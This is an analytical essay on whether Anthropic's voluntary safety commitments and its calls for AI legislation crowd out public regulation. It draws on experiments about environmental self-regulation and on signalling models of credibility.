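Anthropic already had partial versions of several of these. Amodei said it had begun working with embedded evaluators. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), it had also begun to assess the risks of training models and using them internally. Dozens of technical staff had moved to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and more than 100 others were due to follow. Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate* reports that the company had delayed the internal use of one of its most advanced models. The second principle has no full voluntary counterpart, because a company can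 invite testers in and promise to listen to them but cannot give anyone the legal power to overrule it.

Anthropic's conduct is easiest to compare with its request to Congress on the waiting period between finishing a model's training and using it for research on future models. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, while Amodei asked Congress for "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", with an agency able to lengthen it. Accounts differ on how firm even the shorter wait is. Stanton lists it among the steps that Anthropic has taken, while InfoCom calls it a trial that the company plans to run.

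The difference counts partly in Amodei's favour, though a critic could call it hypocritical. Codification is most damaging when the law requires only what the leading company already does, and Amodei asked for a wait at least four times as long as Anthropic's. The likely reason is competition, since a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a law makes them all wait. Amodei compares the wait to the control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it gives people time to study a new model before it helps to build the next. His numbers also work as a disclaimer, because if that study takes two or three months, Anthropic's two weeks are too short by his own standard.

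The danger is that lawmakers will choose a 14-day wait over a 60-day one. Once a leading company operates with a 14-day wait, a rival's lobbyist can argue that 14 days is proven and 60 is speculative. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell's model of quality standards predicts this kind of result when a leading firm commits before the regulator does. Amodei reduced the risk by stating the longer period in the same essay.

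Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. Amodei said that the company wanted to improve the security around the model's weights and the model's alignment, and that no safety or security incident had caused the delay. Denar.mk's *Anthropic и OpenАi повторно предупредуваат за ризиците од пребрзиот развој* reports that he considers six weeks a long time in a race where leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and that he might extend the delay if the work was going too slowly.

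Hot Air reproduces a comment accusing Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as restraint. The comment offers no evidence, but outsiders have little besides the company's word to check it against, because Anthropic chose the original date, the new one and the test for moving it again. The embedded evaluators could help settle such questions, but Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, doubts that they have the full access Amodei promised, because companies also want to protect their intellectual property.

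### The sentence about self-regulation

Stanton reports that Amodei wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". He reasoned that a single defector could endanger the public even if Anthropic and the rest of the industry behaved safely. This is the strongest of the statements and the only one that clearly reaches the top grade, because the danger it describes exists now and Anthropic cannot remove it by being careful.

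The last four words, "as a complete solution", weaken the disclaimer a little. An official could accept it literally and still trust self-regulation as most of a solution, with a modest law to cover the rest. Some early readers ignored those words. Stanton introduced the quotation by writing, without a qualifier, that big tech should not be trusted to regulate itself. Mowshowitz called the sentence conclusive and treated it as a polite way of laughing at the idea that companies would behave responsibly by themselves. Two readers are not many, and Mowshowitz already wanted stricter rules, but they show that an audience can overlook the caveat and read the disclaimer as stronger than it is. The usual fear is that the audience will forget the disclaimer and remember the good conduct.

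The sentence's effect depends more on its point about defection than on its qualifier. Amodei argues that the public is only as safe as the least careful frontier developer allows. If so, Anthropic's good conduct is no evidence that a law can wait, and an official who cites the RSP as a reason for delay has misunderstood the problem. No earlier statement responds as directly to the belief that the problem is already handled.

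The sentence does nothing, though, to correct excessive trust in Anthropic. It describes a case where Anthropic operates completely safely and the danger comes from elsewhere, so an official could accept it fully and support a law aimed at Anthropic's competitors. To find a warning about the company's own behaviour, the official would have to combine the sentence with Amodei's admission in September about choosing what to leave out of the company's reports, or compare the figures of 14 and 60.

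Other parts of the essay are in tension with the warning. Amodei restates his theory of a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices spread because recruits and customers prefer them. When candidates accept a job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in it. He calls these forces very strong and thinks Anthropic's record validates the strategy. A reader who believes him about the market has less reason to fear a defector, although market pressure could sway most companies and still fail to sway one.

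Amodei also makes a new promise. After writing that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, he adds in parentheses that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". No law requires this, and Anthropic itself would decide whether its beliefs had changed. Mowshowitz could find no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognize that moment and then act on it. Amodei is asking readers to rely on self-regulation when the stakes are highest, although he tells them in the same essay not to trust it as a complete solution.

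### What Anthropic has asked to have codified

In 2023 Amodei rejected the literal claim that Anthropic wants its own policy made law, and what the company has asked for since then has changed over time. The claim is still a common summary of Anthropic's position. Hot Air, for example, writes that Amodei wants to export Anthropic's model to every company. The summary has some basis, since the October 2024 version of the RSP said that risk governance should be "proportional, iterative, and exportable", and the November essay offers the company's experience as a demonstration for lawmakers.

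| Date | What the law should require | Was Anthropic already doing it? | Strength of the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Testing and auditing that draw on the best parts of several companies' policies | Testing, yes; no public authority audited it | Law would be useful |
| October 2024 | A published policy like the RSP, published risk evaluations, a way to verify them, and incentives for stronger policies | It published its policy, but outsiders could not verify compliance | Law will soon be necessary |
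| June 2025 | A published testing policy and disclosure of safety steps before release | Yes, according to Amodei | Law would be useful and could become necessary |
| June 2026 | Third-party testing for four dangers, with government power to block a release | No government had this power over it | Law is necessary |
| September 2026 | Common standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support | Only the evaluators who would check compliance, whom it had promised to admit | Law is necessary, with voluntary action in the meantime |
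| November 2026 | The five principles, including a wait of 60 to 90 days | In part, with a wait of 14 days | Voluntary action is unsafe without law |

The summary fits 2025 best. Even then, Anthropic asked for a law that would require companies to have and publish a policy but let them decide what it said. A competitor could comply with a much weaker policy than the RSP. For anyone worried about legitimization, this is a more serious complaint than the usual one, because a law that actually copied the RSP's thresholds and safeguards would have bound the rest of the industry more tightly.

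The summary is wrong about Amodei's central request from June 2026 onward. The RSP leaves decisions about training and release to Anthropic's managers and board, but Amodei wanted the government to be able to overrule them. In November he extended that request to training and internal use.

Where a disclosure law already applies, Anthropic has kept its legal compliance document separate from the RSP. Its Transparency Hub, a website about its voluntary commitments, lists a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside the RSP. Mowshowitz says Anthropic wrote this framework for California's SB 53, and he takes it as a sign that a developer will write one document for the law and another that it actually means to follow.

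## Measuring how officials and voters respond when companies regulate themselves

Anthropic's warnings grew blunter between 2023 and 2026, but there is only indirect evidence on whether blunter warnings change what officials want. Political scientists have measured crowding out, the fall in support for public regulation that private self-regulation causes, mostly for environmental problems such as overfishing and plastic waste. Their experiments give an idea of how large the fall is and how many companies have to join a voluntary programme before it happens. The experiments most relevant to Anthropic's warnings test what happens when people learn that a programme is weak.

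### The environmental experiments

The fullest results come from Malhotra and colleagues, who ran their main experiments between 2013 and 2016 on activists, voters and officials, three groups that might demand a law. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, an American bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed an online petition about climate change. The voters were 1,708 American adults, weighted to match the population. There were two samples of officials, 923 in 2015 and 608 in 2016.

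Respondents considered some of six possible laws. One would require every new car to get at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020. The others would ban genetically modified foods, a class of insecticides that critics blame for killing bees, plastic food packaging, wind turbines in places where birds might be at risk, and the sale of bluefin tuna. Each question gave an argument for each side and asked for an opinion. The researchers then described a voluntary programme and asked again. For tuna, they asked whether the government should still ban the sale if all tuna companies had voluntarily agreed not to fish in 40 percent of the waters where bluefin live. A follow-up question changed "all" to "half", or "half" to "all".

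The programmes varied in how many companies took part (breadth) and how much each company did (depth). A shallow tuna programme protected 20 percent of the waters instead of 40. The table shows how far support for regulation moved on a scale from 0 to 100. Most entries are ranges because the researchers made separate estimates for the first, second and third issue a respondent considered.

| Group | All companies, deep | All companies, shallow | Half the companies, deep | Half the companies, shallow |
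|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, 2015 | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

Voters responded similarly. Programmes substantially lowered voters' support for regulation, and lowered it more when all the companies joined than when half did, but voters didn't distinguish between deep programmes and shallow ones.

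Activists' support for regulation fell more than officials' support did, which is a little surprising because committed environmentalists might seem harder to placate. Their support may simply have started higher, leaving more room for it to fall. Either way, the result matters for the worry about legitimization because legislators often act on problems that campaigners press on them. A voluntary programme that quiets campaigners can therefore delay a law without persuading any legislators.

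A shift of 10 or 20 points can decide a close political fight. In simulations described by Malhotra (2019), the side that wanted regulation dominated in 68 percent of cases when companies did nothing, 16 percent when all companies adopted a shallow programme, and 4 percent when they all adopted a deep one. The exact percentages depend on how the researchers modelled the contest, so they deserve less weight than the survey results.

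The surveys asked the same people the same question more than once, so respondents might have changed their answers because they thought the researchers expected it. Malhotra and colleagues checked this in March 2018 with about 2,000 new respondents on the insecticide ban and another 2,000 on tuna. Some gave an opinion before and after reading about a programme, and others only afterwards. The programmes lowered support by nearly the same amount whether people were asked once or twice, so the repeated question does not seem to explain the result.

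The officials are a rougher match for the people who decide on AI laws. About three quarters of the 2015 sample held local posts, such as council member or mayor, and 11 percent worked at the federal level. Only 9 percent of invited officials completed that survey, and 6 percent completed the next one. But the invitations did not advertise a survey about the environment, and the effects in the 2015 sample did not vary much by level of government.

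The questions were also hypothetical. Respondents had to suppose that the tuna companies would keep their word, and they never heard a campaigner argue otherwise. A real programme faces public doubt and campaigners' criticism, which suggests that the experiments overstate the effect. But a real programme also runs for years, with press releases and meetings, while survey respondents read one paragraph about it, so the experiments could instead understate the effect.

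### How many companies have to join

The 2017 working paper by Malhotra and colleagues reported crowding out "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the abstract of the published article, they instead wrote that they saw the effects "most strongly when all companies" joined. The published wording allows that an AI programme could harm the prospects for a law even if several important developers refuse to join, whereas the earlier wording does not.

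The 2016 survey of officials tested this directly, using five levels of participation and four of the six issues. The table's middle column uses only the first programme each official read about on each issue, and the right-hand column uses all the answers.

| Share of companies taking part | Change in average support, 0 to 100 scale | Change in percentage of officials in favour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −4 | −2 |
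| 55% | −2 | +1 |
| 75% | −4 | −3 |
| 95% | −8 | −6 |
| 100% | −14 | −11 |

The published wording fits these figures better. Support fell only slightly until participation passed 75 percent, and then it fell quickly. More than two fifths of the total effect came from the last step, when participation rose from 95 to 100 percent. Malhotra suggests that a programme with every company in it may look like a true substitute for public regulation. This makes sense, because one of the main attractions of a law is that it binds companies that would otherwise stay out, and with full participation there are none.

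The effect of partial programmes may also be larger than the main results imply. Many respondents read about a programme that half the companies had joined just after reading about one that all had joined, and half an industry looks unimpressive by comparison. An official briefed on AI safety policies hasn't just heard about a better version, so the fairer figure comes from the first programme each respondent read about. On that measure, a programme covering half the industry lowered support by 6 to 8 points among the Audubon affiliates and by 4 points among the officials in the 2015 survey. These estimates are less precise because they use only a fraction of the data, but they are a reason not to treat the effect of partial participation as zero.

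### Learning that a programme is weak

No one in these experiments read a disclaimer. The closest thing to one is the shallow programme, because what people read about it suggested that the companies were doing less. If this information works like a warning, support for regulation should fall less than it does under a deep programme.

Support did fall less, though not by much. When all companies took part, making the programme shallow removed between a sixth and a third of the loss among officials, and between a fifth and a half among activists. It made no difference among voters. Among officials reading about their first programme on their first issue, support fell by 9 points whether or not the programme was shallow. These fractions are rough estimates of *f*, the share of the lost support that a disclaimer restores among people who hear and believe it. They are well below the 0.8 in the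 earlier invented example.

These findings may understate what a real disclaimer could do. Malhotra and colleagues gave respondents a lower number without telling them it was low, and few people know enough to judge that themselves. Respondents also had reason to be impressed by the offers. Only 2 to 3 percent of the world's oceans were protected from tuna fishing at the time, so even the "shallow" promise to leave 20 percent of bluefin waters alone was a big step. The shallow packaging programme promised 30 percent recycled content when most companies used well under 10 percent. A company that says "this is not enough" gives its audience a judgement that respondents had to make for themselves.

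However, the shallow programme did less for the tuna, so people had a good reason to want more regulation. A disclaimer doesn't change a company's conduct or any reassurance people take from that conduct.

### Accusing companies of greenwashing

A Swiss experiment came closer to testing an explicit warning, although the warning came from a critic. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, surveyed 2,112 people of voting age in late 2019. Half the survey concerned plastic waste from shops and the other half emissions from imported cars. One group read a neutral text about a procedure in the Swiss parliament. Another read about the companies' voluntary measures, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5 percent of the plastic waste of Swiss households.

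The last group read the same text about voluntary action, followed by a mock magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they were. In the version about shops, environmental experts said that disposable paper products were no better than plastic ones, and the article said such environmental claims were frequently "a bold lie". To make sure people read the texts, Kolcava hid the button for the next page for up to 20 seconds and asked a comprehension question.

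People who read the accusation rated the companies' measures as less effective than the neutral group did, by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, or about 11 points on a scale from 0 to 100. But their support for mandatory reporting, and for legislation to cut the use of disposable products or of petrol and diesel cars, did not differ significantly from the neutral group's. They were 0.16 points more favourable to mandatory reporting than people who had read only about the voluntary measures, which is less than 3 points out of 100, and the difference was only marginally significant.

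This suggests that disclaimers may not work, since the Swiss respondents seem to have accepted that the voluntary measures were ineffective but still didn't ask for a law. Part of the reason may be that they saw other ways to respond. In the plastic version, the accusation made people more likely to say that consumers were responsible for the problem, and Kolcava suggests that some of them felt obliged to make up for the companies' failings by shopping differently. With frontier AI, consumers can't prevent harms such as cyberattacks by switching chatbots, so more of them would probably look to the government.

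It is also hard to judge from the experiment whether a warning repairs the harm done by a voluntary programme, because the programme did little harm. Reading about the companies' voluntary measures did not significantly lower support for either kind of law in either industry. The largest drop, in support for mandatory reporting by shops, was about 4 points out of 100. Support for legislation on disposable products was already high, at 5.1 out of 7 in the neutral group, so it had little room to rise.

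Support did fall among respondents on the political left and those with strong environmental views, who became less favourable to government intervention after reading about the voluntary measures. The accusation raised their support, but not above that of the neutral group. Among respondents on the right, the text about voluntary measures, if anything, slightly increased support for regulation, and the accusation increased it further. Kolcava thinks they may have seen a law as a minimum standard that would follow what the companies had begun. Kolcava did not design the experiment around these subgroups, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

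An accusation is also a different thing from an admission. Kolcava works with a framework that can be written

*R* = *R*(*P*(*L*), *M*(*L*)).

Here *R* is public demand for another unit of regulation, and *L* is how much people think companies are already doing. *P* is the benefit people expect from more regulation, and *M* is how costly they think further action would be for the companies. When *L* rises, *P* falls and *M* rises, and both changes reduce *R*. *L* depends on how effective the companies' measures seem and how credible the companies are.

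A greenwashing accusation makes a company's policy look less effective and the company less credible, so *R* should rise. When Anthropic says that its own policy is not enough, the policy should also look less effective, but the company may look more honest. If the gain in credibility is large enough, *L* could go up. The Swiss accusation should have lowered both effectiveness and credibility, yet it changed support for a law very little. A company's own disclaimer should change support even less, unless people pay more attention to an admission than to an attack, which is possible but which this experiment could not show.

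### When corporate action raises support for a law

Dana and Nadler tested two opposing predictions. Once companies act on an issue, people might want a law less because the private sector seems to be handling the problem, or more because the companies' action draws attention to an issue that needs regulating. Their two studies gave some support to the second prediction, though the effects depended on participants' political orientation.

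The two teams asked about different kinds of law, which may explain why this result seems to contradict those on tuna and plastic. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require practices some companies had already chosen to adopt, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs. Most of the laws in the earlier experiments went much further than the voluntary programme. Companies that promised more recycled plastic faced a ban on plastic packaging, and companies that promised cars with 50 miles per gallon faced a requirement of 60. Voluntary conduct could help a law that requires the same thing by showing that it is practical, but hurt a stricter law by making it look excessive.

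No experiment has tested this way of reconciling the findings, but it fits the history of AI legislation well. Anthropic's conduct plausibly helped California's SB 53, which codified existing practice. The laws that Amodei asked for in June and November 2026, which would let a government block a model, go far beyond what any company does voluntarily. If this explanation is right, voluntary conduct is more likely to weaken support for those laws, which Amodei now says are necessary.

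Dana and Nadler also suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements to inform the public. For Anthropic, that would mean treating its disclaimer as part of the case for a particular bill, which is more useful than a general remark about the limits of voluntary action. Who gives the endorsement may matter a good deal. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes a project on whether, for example, McDonald's giving up eggs from caged hens affects its customers' support for a law against cages. Anthropic's support for AI regulation is less surprising than a fast-food chain's support for hen welfare, because Anthropic already has a reputation for worrying about AI.

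### Forestalling a law without deceiving anyone

The experiments don't quite support the idea that crowding out is a mistake that better information would correct. Respondents who read that tuna companies would stay out of 40 percent of the waters also knew that the companies would keep fishing in the other 60 percent, yet support for a ban still fell.

In some economic models, it is sensible for citizens to stop pushing for a law when companies regulate themselves. Dana and Nadler cite one such model, by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, for the point that self-regulation can save transaction costs. In that model, citizens have to spend time and money to get a law, and companies know this, so they voluntarily do just enough to make a campaign not worthwhile. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law is worth 10 to citizens and campaigning for it costs them 4, so they would gain 6 by campaigning.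 If companies offer voluntary measures worth 6, citizens have no reason to campaign, and the companies avoid the stricter law. Citizens are no worse off than if they had campaigned and won, and the companies are better off.

If a company in this model announced that its measures are worth only 6 and that a law would be worth 10, nothing would change, because everybody already knew that. But if the company helped with the campaign, by testifying for the bill or paying for some of the work, and cut the citizens' cost from 4 to 2, voluntary measures would have to be worth 8 to prevent the law. The company might also know more about the danger than the public does. If it convinced people that the law was worth 15, campaigning would gain them 11, and measures worth 6 would fall far short of satisfying them.

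On this model, a disclaimer is most useful for conveying how bad the danger is and least useful for conveying that voluntary measures are imperfect. Anthropic's 2023 statements mostly conveyed that voluntary measures are imperfect. Its 2026 warnings convey much more about how bad the danger is, if people believe them.

*Private Politics and Public Regulation* adds activists who can boycott a company. Egorov and Harstad analysed an early version of the model with and without a public regulator. Without one, the possibility of self-regulation hurts the company and helps activists, who will keep up a costly boycott in the hope that the company will give in. A regulator reverses these results. The company regulates itself to preempt public regulation, and activists start and continue boycotts to make public regulation more likely. In this setting, a voluntary measure that satisfies the activists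 reduces the pressure for public regulation, which is another reason to take the large effects on the Audubon members and petition signers seriously.

These models assume that the company wants to avoid the law. Anthropic says it doesn't, but even if that is true, its conduct could have the same effect. Citizens in the tuna experiment reacted to what the companies did without being told why they did it. The models also don't settle whether avoiding the law is bad. The administrative savings that Egorov and Harstad find might justify a delay when a problem builds up slowly, but hardly when the harm could be sudden and irreversible.

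### Whether AI developers meet the participation condition

Participation by one careful laboratory is far below the levels at which support for regulation fell sharply. The smallest programme in the experiments covered half the industry and had a small effect, and none of the experiments tested a single company acting alone. On this evidence, a minister who knows only that Anthropic has a strict policy and its rivals have none would probably want a law about as much as before.

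But Anthropic hasn't been alone for some time. Twelve companies had published frontier safety policies by December 2025, which agrees with Williams and Freund's count of eleven that followed Anthropic. Whether twelve is nearly everyone depends on who counts as a frontier developer:

- An official who thinks of the industry as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind sees full participation.
- Measured against the sixteen companies that signed the Seoul commitments, twelve is 75 percent, although the two lists need not contain the same names. At that level, average support among the officials in the 2016 survey fell by 4 points.
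- If the industry includes every company in the world that might train a dangerous model in the next few years, the share is lower, and nobody can calculate it because some of those companies may not exist yet.

Officials like the first are the ones to worry about, and they probably aren't rare. People tend to judge an industry by its best-known members. Joint pledges encourage this, because a photograph of several chief executives at the White House makes it look as if the whole industry has agreed to something.

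The twelve policies also differ in what they promise, whereas the tuna companies in the experiment all made the same promise. Someone who compared the policies might decide that only a few developers were really taking part. But the experiment's results suggest that most people won't compare them, because officials responded much more to how many companies had joined than to how much they had promised, and voters responded only to the number. Malhotra concludes that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". In AI, a company with a vague policy may do almost as much to make the industry look responsible as one with a strict policy.

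Critics should therefore worry less about Anthropic's own good conduct, which probably does little direct harm to the prospects for a law, and more about its success in getting other companies to imitate it. Every company that adopts a policy in Amodei's "Race to the Top" moves the industry closer to the point at which support for regulation dropped in the experiments. Anthropic can reasonably answer that twelve companies with policies are safer than one, even if some of the policies are weak. Wider adoption can make the industry safer and still reduce support for regulation.

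The participation results also suggest that it may be more effective for Anthropic to point to developers outside the system than to criticize its own policy. Officials' support fell by 14 points when they learned that all companies had joined, but by 8 points when 95 percent had, a difference of 6 points. In the earlier survey, making the programme shallow reduced the drop in officials' support by at most 4 points. Amodei came close to the first approach in November 2026, when he warned about a single defector.

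This argument ought to be stronger for AI than it was for tuna. If 5 percent of tuna boats ignore a voluntary limit, they catch roughly 5 percent of the tuna, but if one AI developer in twenty ignores the precautions, its model could in principle cause the whole catastrophe. Participation of 95 percent should therefore barely reassure an official who understands this. Still, the possibility that a company will defect later is less vivid than the knowledge that one has refused to join, and the experiments tested only refusals to join.

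### An experiment on a company that calls its own programme inadequate

No published experiment seems to have tested how AI companies' voluntary commitments affect support for AI laws. The environmental studies didn't test a company that calls its own programme inadequate, either. Researchers could test both at once without inventing new methods. They would assign officials and voters at random to one of six groups:

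| Group | What its members read |
|---|---|
| A | A neutral text on how a legislature handles bills |
| B | A description of an AI company's voluntary safety policy |
| C | The policy, plus the company's statement that a law would be a useful addition |
| D | The policy, plus the company's statement that the public is in danger without a law, because one careless developer could cause a catastrophe |
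| E | The policy, plus the statement from D in the mouth of an independent expert |
| F | The statement from D, made by a company that has no voluntary policy |

If support for a law is lower in B than in A, the policy crowds out regulation. Comparing D with B shows the strong disclaimer's effect, and comparing D with C shows whether its strength matters. Comparing D with A bears most directly on the dispute, because it shows whether the disclaimer eliminates the worry or only reduces it. E shows whether it matters that the company itself is speaking, and F shows whether Anthropic would do better to campaign without a policy. In each of groups B to E, half the respondents would read that no other developer has such a policy, and half that all the leading developers do.

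All respondents would then give their opinion of two laws. One would require companies to publish a safety policy and follow it, which is close to what many already do. The other would let the government block the release of a dangerous model. If the reconciliation of the tuna and cage-free results is right, the voluntary policy should raise support for the first law and lower it for the second. The researchers should also ask whether the legislature ought to act this session or could wait until the next, because the legitimization worry is largely about delay and none of the environmental surveys asked about timing. They should also ask whether respondents believed the company's statement.

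The experiment would need to be large. Answers to questions like these vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 32 points on a scale from 0 to 100 if AI resembles the topics in Kolcava's survey. The usual formula for comparing two equal groups, with an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 percent significance level, is

*n* ≈ 15.7 × σ² / δ²,

where *n* is the number of people in each group, σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference to detect. If a policy costs 10 points of support and the disclaimer restores 4 of them, δ is 4 and each group needs about 1,000 people. Showing that the disclaimer eliminates the worry is harder still. To rule out that group D is more than 3 points below group A, when the two are in fact equal, takes about 1,400 people in each.

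It is easy to recruit that many voters but difficult to recruit that many officials. At the 9 percent response rate of the 2015 survey, two groups of 1,000 officials would take about 22,000 invitations. Asking for opinions both before and after people read the text would reduce the required sample, because each person's first answer explains much of the second. If the correlation between the two is 0.7, the required sample falls by about half. The 2018 check on tuna and insecticides suggests that asking twice wouldn't distort the results. With officials, it would also make sense to drop groups C and E and keep the comparisons that matter most.

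To make the test more realistic, the researchers could add a second stage two weeks later, asking the same people what they remembered about the company without reminding them. If few recalled the disclaimer, the first stage would have overstated its effect. The researchers could then show half of the respondents a letter from a trade association that opposes the bill and cites the company's policy as proof that the industry is already acting.

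## Judging whether a company's call for its own regulation is believed

A warning has no effect on officials who think the company doesn't mean it. In the invented example above, half of the officials who heard Anthropic's warning believed it, but nobody seems to have measured the real share. Experiments on persuasion and economic models of signalling suggest that the share depends mostly on whether officials think a law would hurt the company.

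### Arguing against one's own interest

When a speaker recommends something that would benefit him, listeners can put it down to self-interest. If the recommendation would hurt him, that explanation fails, and listeners are more likely to conclude that he says it because it is true.

Walster, Aronson and Abrahams (1966) tested whether speakers are more persuasive when they argue against their own interest. In *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator*, a criminal and a prosecutor argued for either stronger or weaker law enforcement. The criminal persuaded few people when he wanted weaker enforcement, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he wanted it stronger. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* still uses the criminal as an example of how arguing against one's own interest earns trust.

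*Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change* (Wood, 1978) describes a later experiment, closer to a dispute over regulation, that Wood ran with Alice Eagly and Shelly Chaiken. Participants read about a small town in the American West whose main employer was polluting a river. The company could overhaul its waste disposal and risk financial trouble, or change gradually and risk ruining the river for good. Participants began with neutral opinions and then read a campaign speech by a lawyer running for mayor, who always took the environmental side. The researchers varied whether he was said to have worked with industrial or environmental interests, and whether he was speaking to company workers or to environmentalists and businessmen who depended on tourism.

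The speech persuaded people more when the lawyer's past or his audience made it surprising. When an environmental background made the speech predictable, participants thought he was sincere but had a biased view of the facts. When he told an audience what it wanted to hear, they thought he was insincere.

An official who sees Amodei as the head of a large AI company should find his call for regulation surprising and therefore persuasive. But Amodei has worked on the risks of AI since at least 2016, and an official who sees him mainly as a safety advocate will expect him to want regulation. That official may think he is sincere and still discount what he says. Repeating the call also makes it less surprising. Terry (2026) wrote in *National Review* that Amodei had "once again" asked for his own proposed rules, and the summary of the article, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*,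 described a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

Amodei's choice of audience may help his credibility. Governments at a safety summit expect to hear that AI needs oversight, but new shareholders don't usually want to hear that the government should be able to block the company's products. He published his November essay about two weeks after the shares began trading, so on this theory it should be more credible than his remarks at Bletchley Park.

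The effect is probably weaker for legislators than for the people in these experiments, because legislators rarely start out neutral and also hear from the company's opponents. Wood drew on an older theory of attitudes to predict that a surprising speaker gains little when the audience strongly disagrees, because listeners then refuse to accept that the facts could explain the speaker's position. A legislator who thinks regulation would ruin the industry may look for a hidden motive instead. Wood also noted that some earlier studies had not found the expected effects. In one, a speaker who said what people expected lost a little credibility but was as persuasive as a speaker about whom they had no expectations.

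How much the speaker matters also depends on how involved the audience is. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people a message with either two or six arguments from a likable or an unlikable speaker. Participants who expected to discuss the topic later changed their minds more when they read six arguments. The speaker's likability affected only those who expected to discuss something else. A committee chair trying to pass an AI bill is more like the involved participants, and a member who is one of hundreds voting on it is more like the uninvolved ones. If likability is a rough proxy for credibility, Anthropic's motives should matter least to the few legislators who know the subject best.

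### What cheap talk can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker gives up nothing to make and that nobody can enforce. It can still be informative if the speaker and the listener want roughly the same thing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed this with a model in which an informed sender advises a receiver, who then makes a decision. The closer their interests are, the more the receiver can rely on the advice.

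A simple version of the model shows why the direction of the company's bias matters. Suppose the right strictness for a law is a number θ between 0 and 1. The company knows θ, while the official thinks every value is equally likely. The official wants a law of strictness θ, and the company wants θ + *b*. If *b* is negative, the company wants a weaker law than the official would choose with full information, and if *b* is positive, it wants a stricter one. For each of them, the loss from a law grows as the square of its distance from the law they want.

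Suppose the company can say only that the danger is "low" or "high", and call the value of θ at which it switches *m*. An official who hears "low" will choose the middle of the lower range, *m*/2, and one who hears "high" will choose (1 + *m*)/2. At the switching point the company must like both laws equally, so the law it wants, *m* + *b*, must lie halfway between them. This gives

*m* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

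If *b* is −0.1, as for an ordinary company that wants lighter regulation, *m* is 0.7. The company says "high" only when θ is above 0.7, so the official responds with a law of strictness 0.85. If *b* is +0.1, as for a company that wants stricter regulation, *m* is 0.3, and the official responds to "high" with a law of strictness 0.65. An official who hears nothing would choose 0.5, so the warning raises the law's strictness by 0.35 if the company wants lighter regulation and by 0.15 if it wants stricter regulation. If *b* is 0.25 or more in either direction, the company's statements convey no information.

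The official in this model knows what the company wants. *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain's dissertation on disclosing conflicts of interest, points out that Crawford and Sobel did not analyse a receiver who lacks full information about the sender's incentives. Officials listening to Anthropic lack that information, because the public argument over its motives is largely about whether its bias, *b*, is positive or negative.

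### Signals that an insincere company would avoid

A costly signal avoids this problem because listeners can judge what the speaker does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence 1973), the standard model, explains why employers might pay more for educated workers even if education teaches them nothing useful. If able people find a degree easier to get than less able people do, it can be worth getting for the first group but not for the second. Employers can then use the degree to tell the groups apart, which they could not do if both found it worth getting.

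An insincere company wants credit for asking to be regulated but doesn't want the law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a company would gain 5 from the credit and lose 100 from the law. Publishing an essay that raises the chance of the law by one percentage point carries an expected loss of 1, so the company will publish it. Campaigning for a particular bill might raise the chance by ten points, for an expected loss of 10, so the company won't campaign. By this reasoning, a call for regulation is credible to the extent that it might succeed. A general statement that voluntary commitments are not enough is unlikely to change any law, so it is weak evidence that the company wants one.

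Expensive voluntary safety measures are also weaker evidence than they seem that a company wants regulation. Amodei writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission, and its six-week delay in pretraining may be another example. These sacrifices would be good evidence that Anthropic cares about safety if outsiders could verify their size. But a company that wants to avoid regulation also has reason to spend money on voluntary measures, to make a law seem unnecessary. Anthropic can show that it wants a law only by spending money, time or goodwill on getting one.

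Judging a company's sincerity by how hard it campaigns for a law can also mislead. If the company would profit from the law, self-interest alone would lead it to campaign as hard as a sincere company would.

### The case that the rules would help Anthropic

Compliance often has fixed costs. A company worth more than a trillion dollars can afford a department that writes risk assessments, while a start-up may not be able to. A rich incumbent can therefore gain from rules that cost it money if they cost its competitors proportionately more.

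Conservative commentators applied this suspicion to the November essay within days. Hot Air noted that Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, and argued that its proposals would shield a few large American developers from competition and push foreign models out of the market. It also argued that only people connected to Anthropic and its associates have the expertise to be evaluators, so the company's friends would inspect its competitors. Such ties are a fair concern, though Hot Air offers no evidence that any evaluator has skewed a finding in Anthropic's favour. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asked who would benefit most from the rules.

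It is reasonable to suspect that Anthropic calls for regulation to gain an advantage, but the versions of this suspicion in Hot Air contradict each other. One social media user paraphrased Amodei as wanting to slow his competitors enough for Anthropic to stay ahead. Another accused him of wanting competitors to wait for Anthropic to catch up. A rule that restrains the most capable model helps companies with less capable ones, so it would help Anthropic only if Anthropic were not in the lead.

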